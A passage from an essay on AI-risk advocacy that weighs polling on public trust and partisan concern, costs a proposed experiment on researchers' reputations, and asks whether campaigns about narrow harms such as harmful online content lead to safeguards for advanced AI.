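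Participants would then report how much they trusted the researcher and decide whether to sign a petition. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in trust from 55 to 50 per cent, the experiment would need about 1,560 people for each version, or 6,240 in all. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for its own trials. That is roughly $4 a person if its figure of 1,600 participants was for each country, or $8 if it covered both. At those prices, recruitment would cost between $26,000 and $51,000. A single interview couldn't show how a researcher's reputation changes over ten years, but it would be better than the guesses both sides now rely on.

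Trust could also split along party lines. In YouGov's figures, conservatives were 3 points more concerned than liberals in 2023, but by 2026 liberals were more concerned by 17 points. If AI risk comes to look like a liberal cause, conservatives may distrust the researchers who study it, whatever those researchers think about deepfakes. So far, broad support for regulation suggests that the split hasn't gone very far. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent of Americans favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

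### Research subjects and public messages

A low score in a message test is a reason to leave extinction off a leaflet, but it has almost no bearing on whether someone should study how to control advanced AI. Engineers who study metal fatigue prevent plane crashes, though few people would march about it. The founder who wrote the essay accepts this point and doesn't want anyone to stop working on catastrophic risk.

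The audience also matters. Many of the politicians who signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on the risk of extinction had a private briefing and time to ask questions, unlike someone glancing at 18 slogans.

Public demand is already strong in some areas where research on control would be useful. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of Americans thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. Advocates can win these people's support for independent standards without warning them about extinction. Someone still has to work out what the standards should test and what result should stop a release, and researchers who study control are well placed to do that.

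The founder's essay makes the more ambitious claim that campaigns about narrow harms can lead to safeguards against much larger ones. Its main example is the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram. A coroner later attributed her death partly to the negative effects of online content. The case helped shift the debate from children's habits to how companies design their products, and the Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than the material she saw. The essay adds that the government extended the Act to AI chatbots after the Grok scandal.

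This is a good example of a law expanding, but every expansion protects users from content or products, and none deals with an AI system that its developer can't control. The essay also lists California's law on companion chatbots next to SB 53, passed in the same session, but doesn't show that public anger about the chatbots helped SB 53 pass. The essay calls the link between narrow harms and safeguards for the most advanced models "unproven", which seems right, so a group shouldn't use that link as its reason to hire the deepfake researcher.

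Public opinion should influence the choice of research more when a plan depends on people's cooperation. A long halt to AI development, which Barnett and Scher want governments to be able to impose, could fail if voters turned against it after a month. Researchers could ask people how many days without online banking or hospital booking systems they would accept during a shutdown, and whom they would trust to tell them the danger was real. The officials now planning for such an emergency would learn more from the answers than from another poll on whether AI might end humanity.
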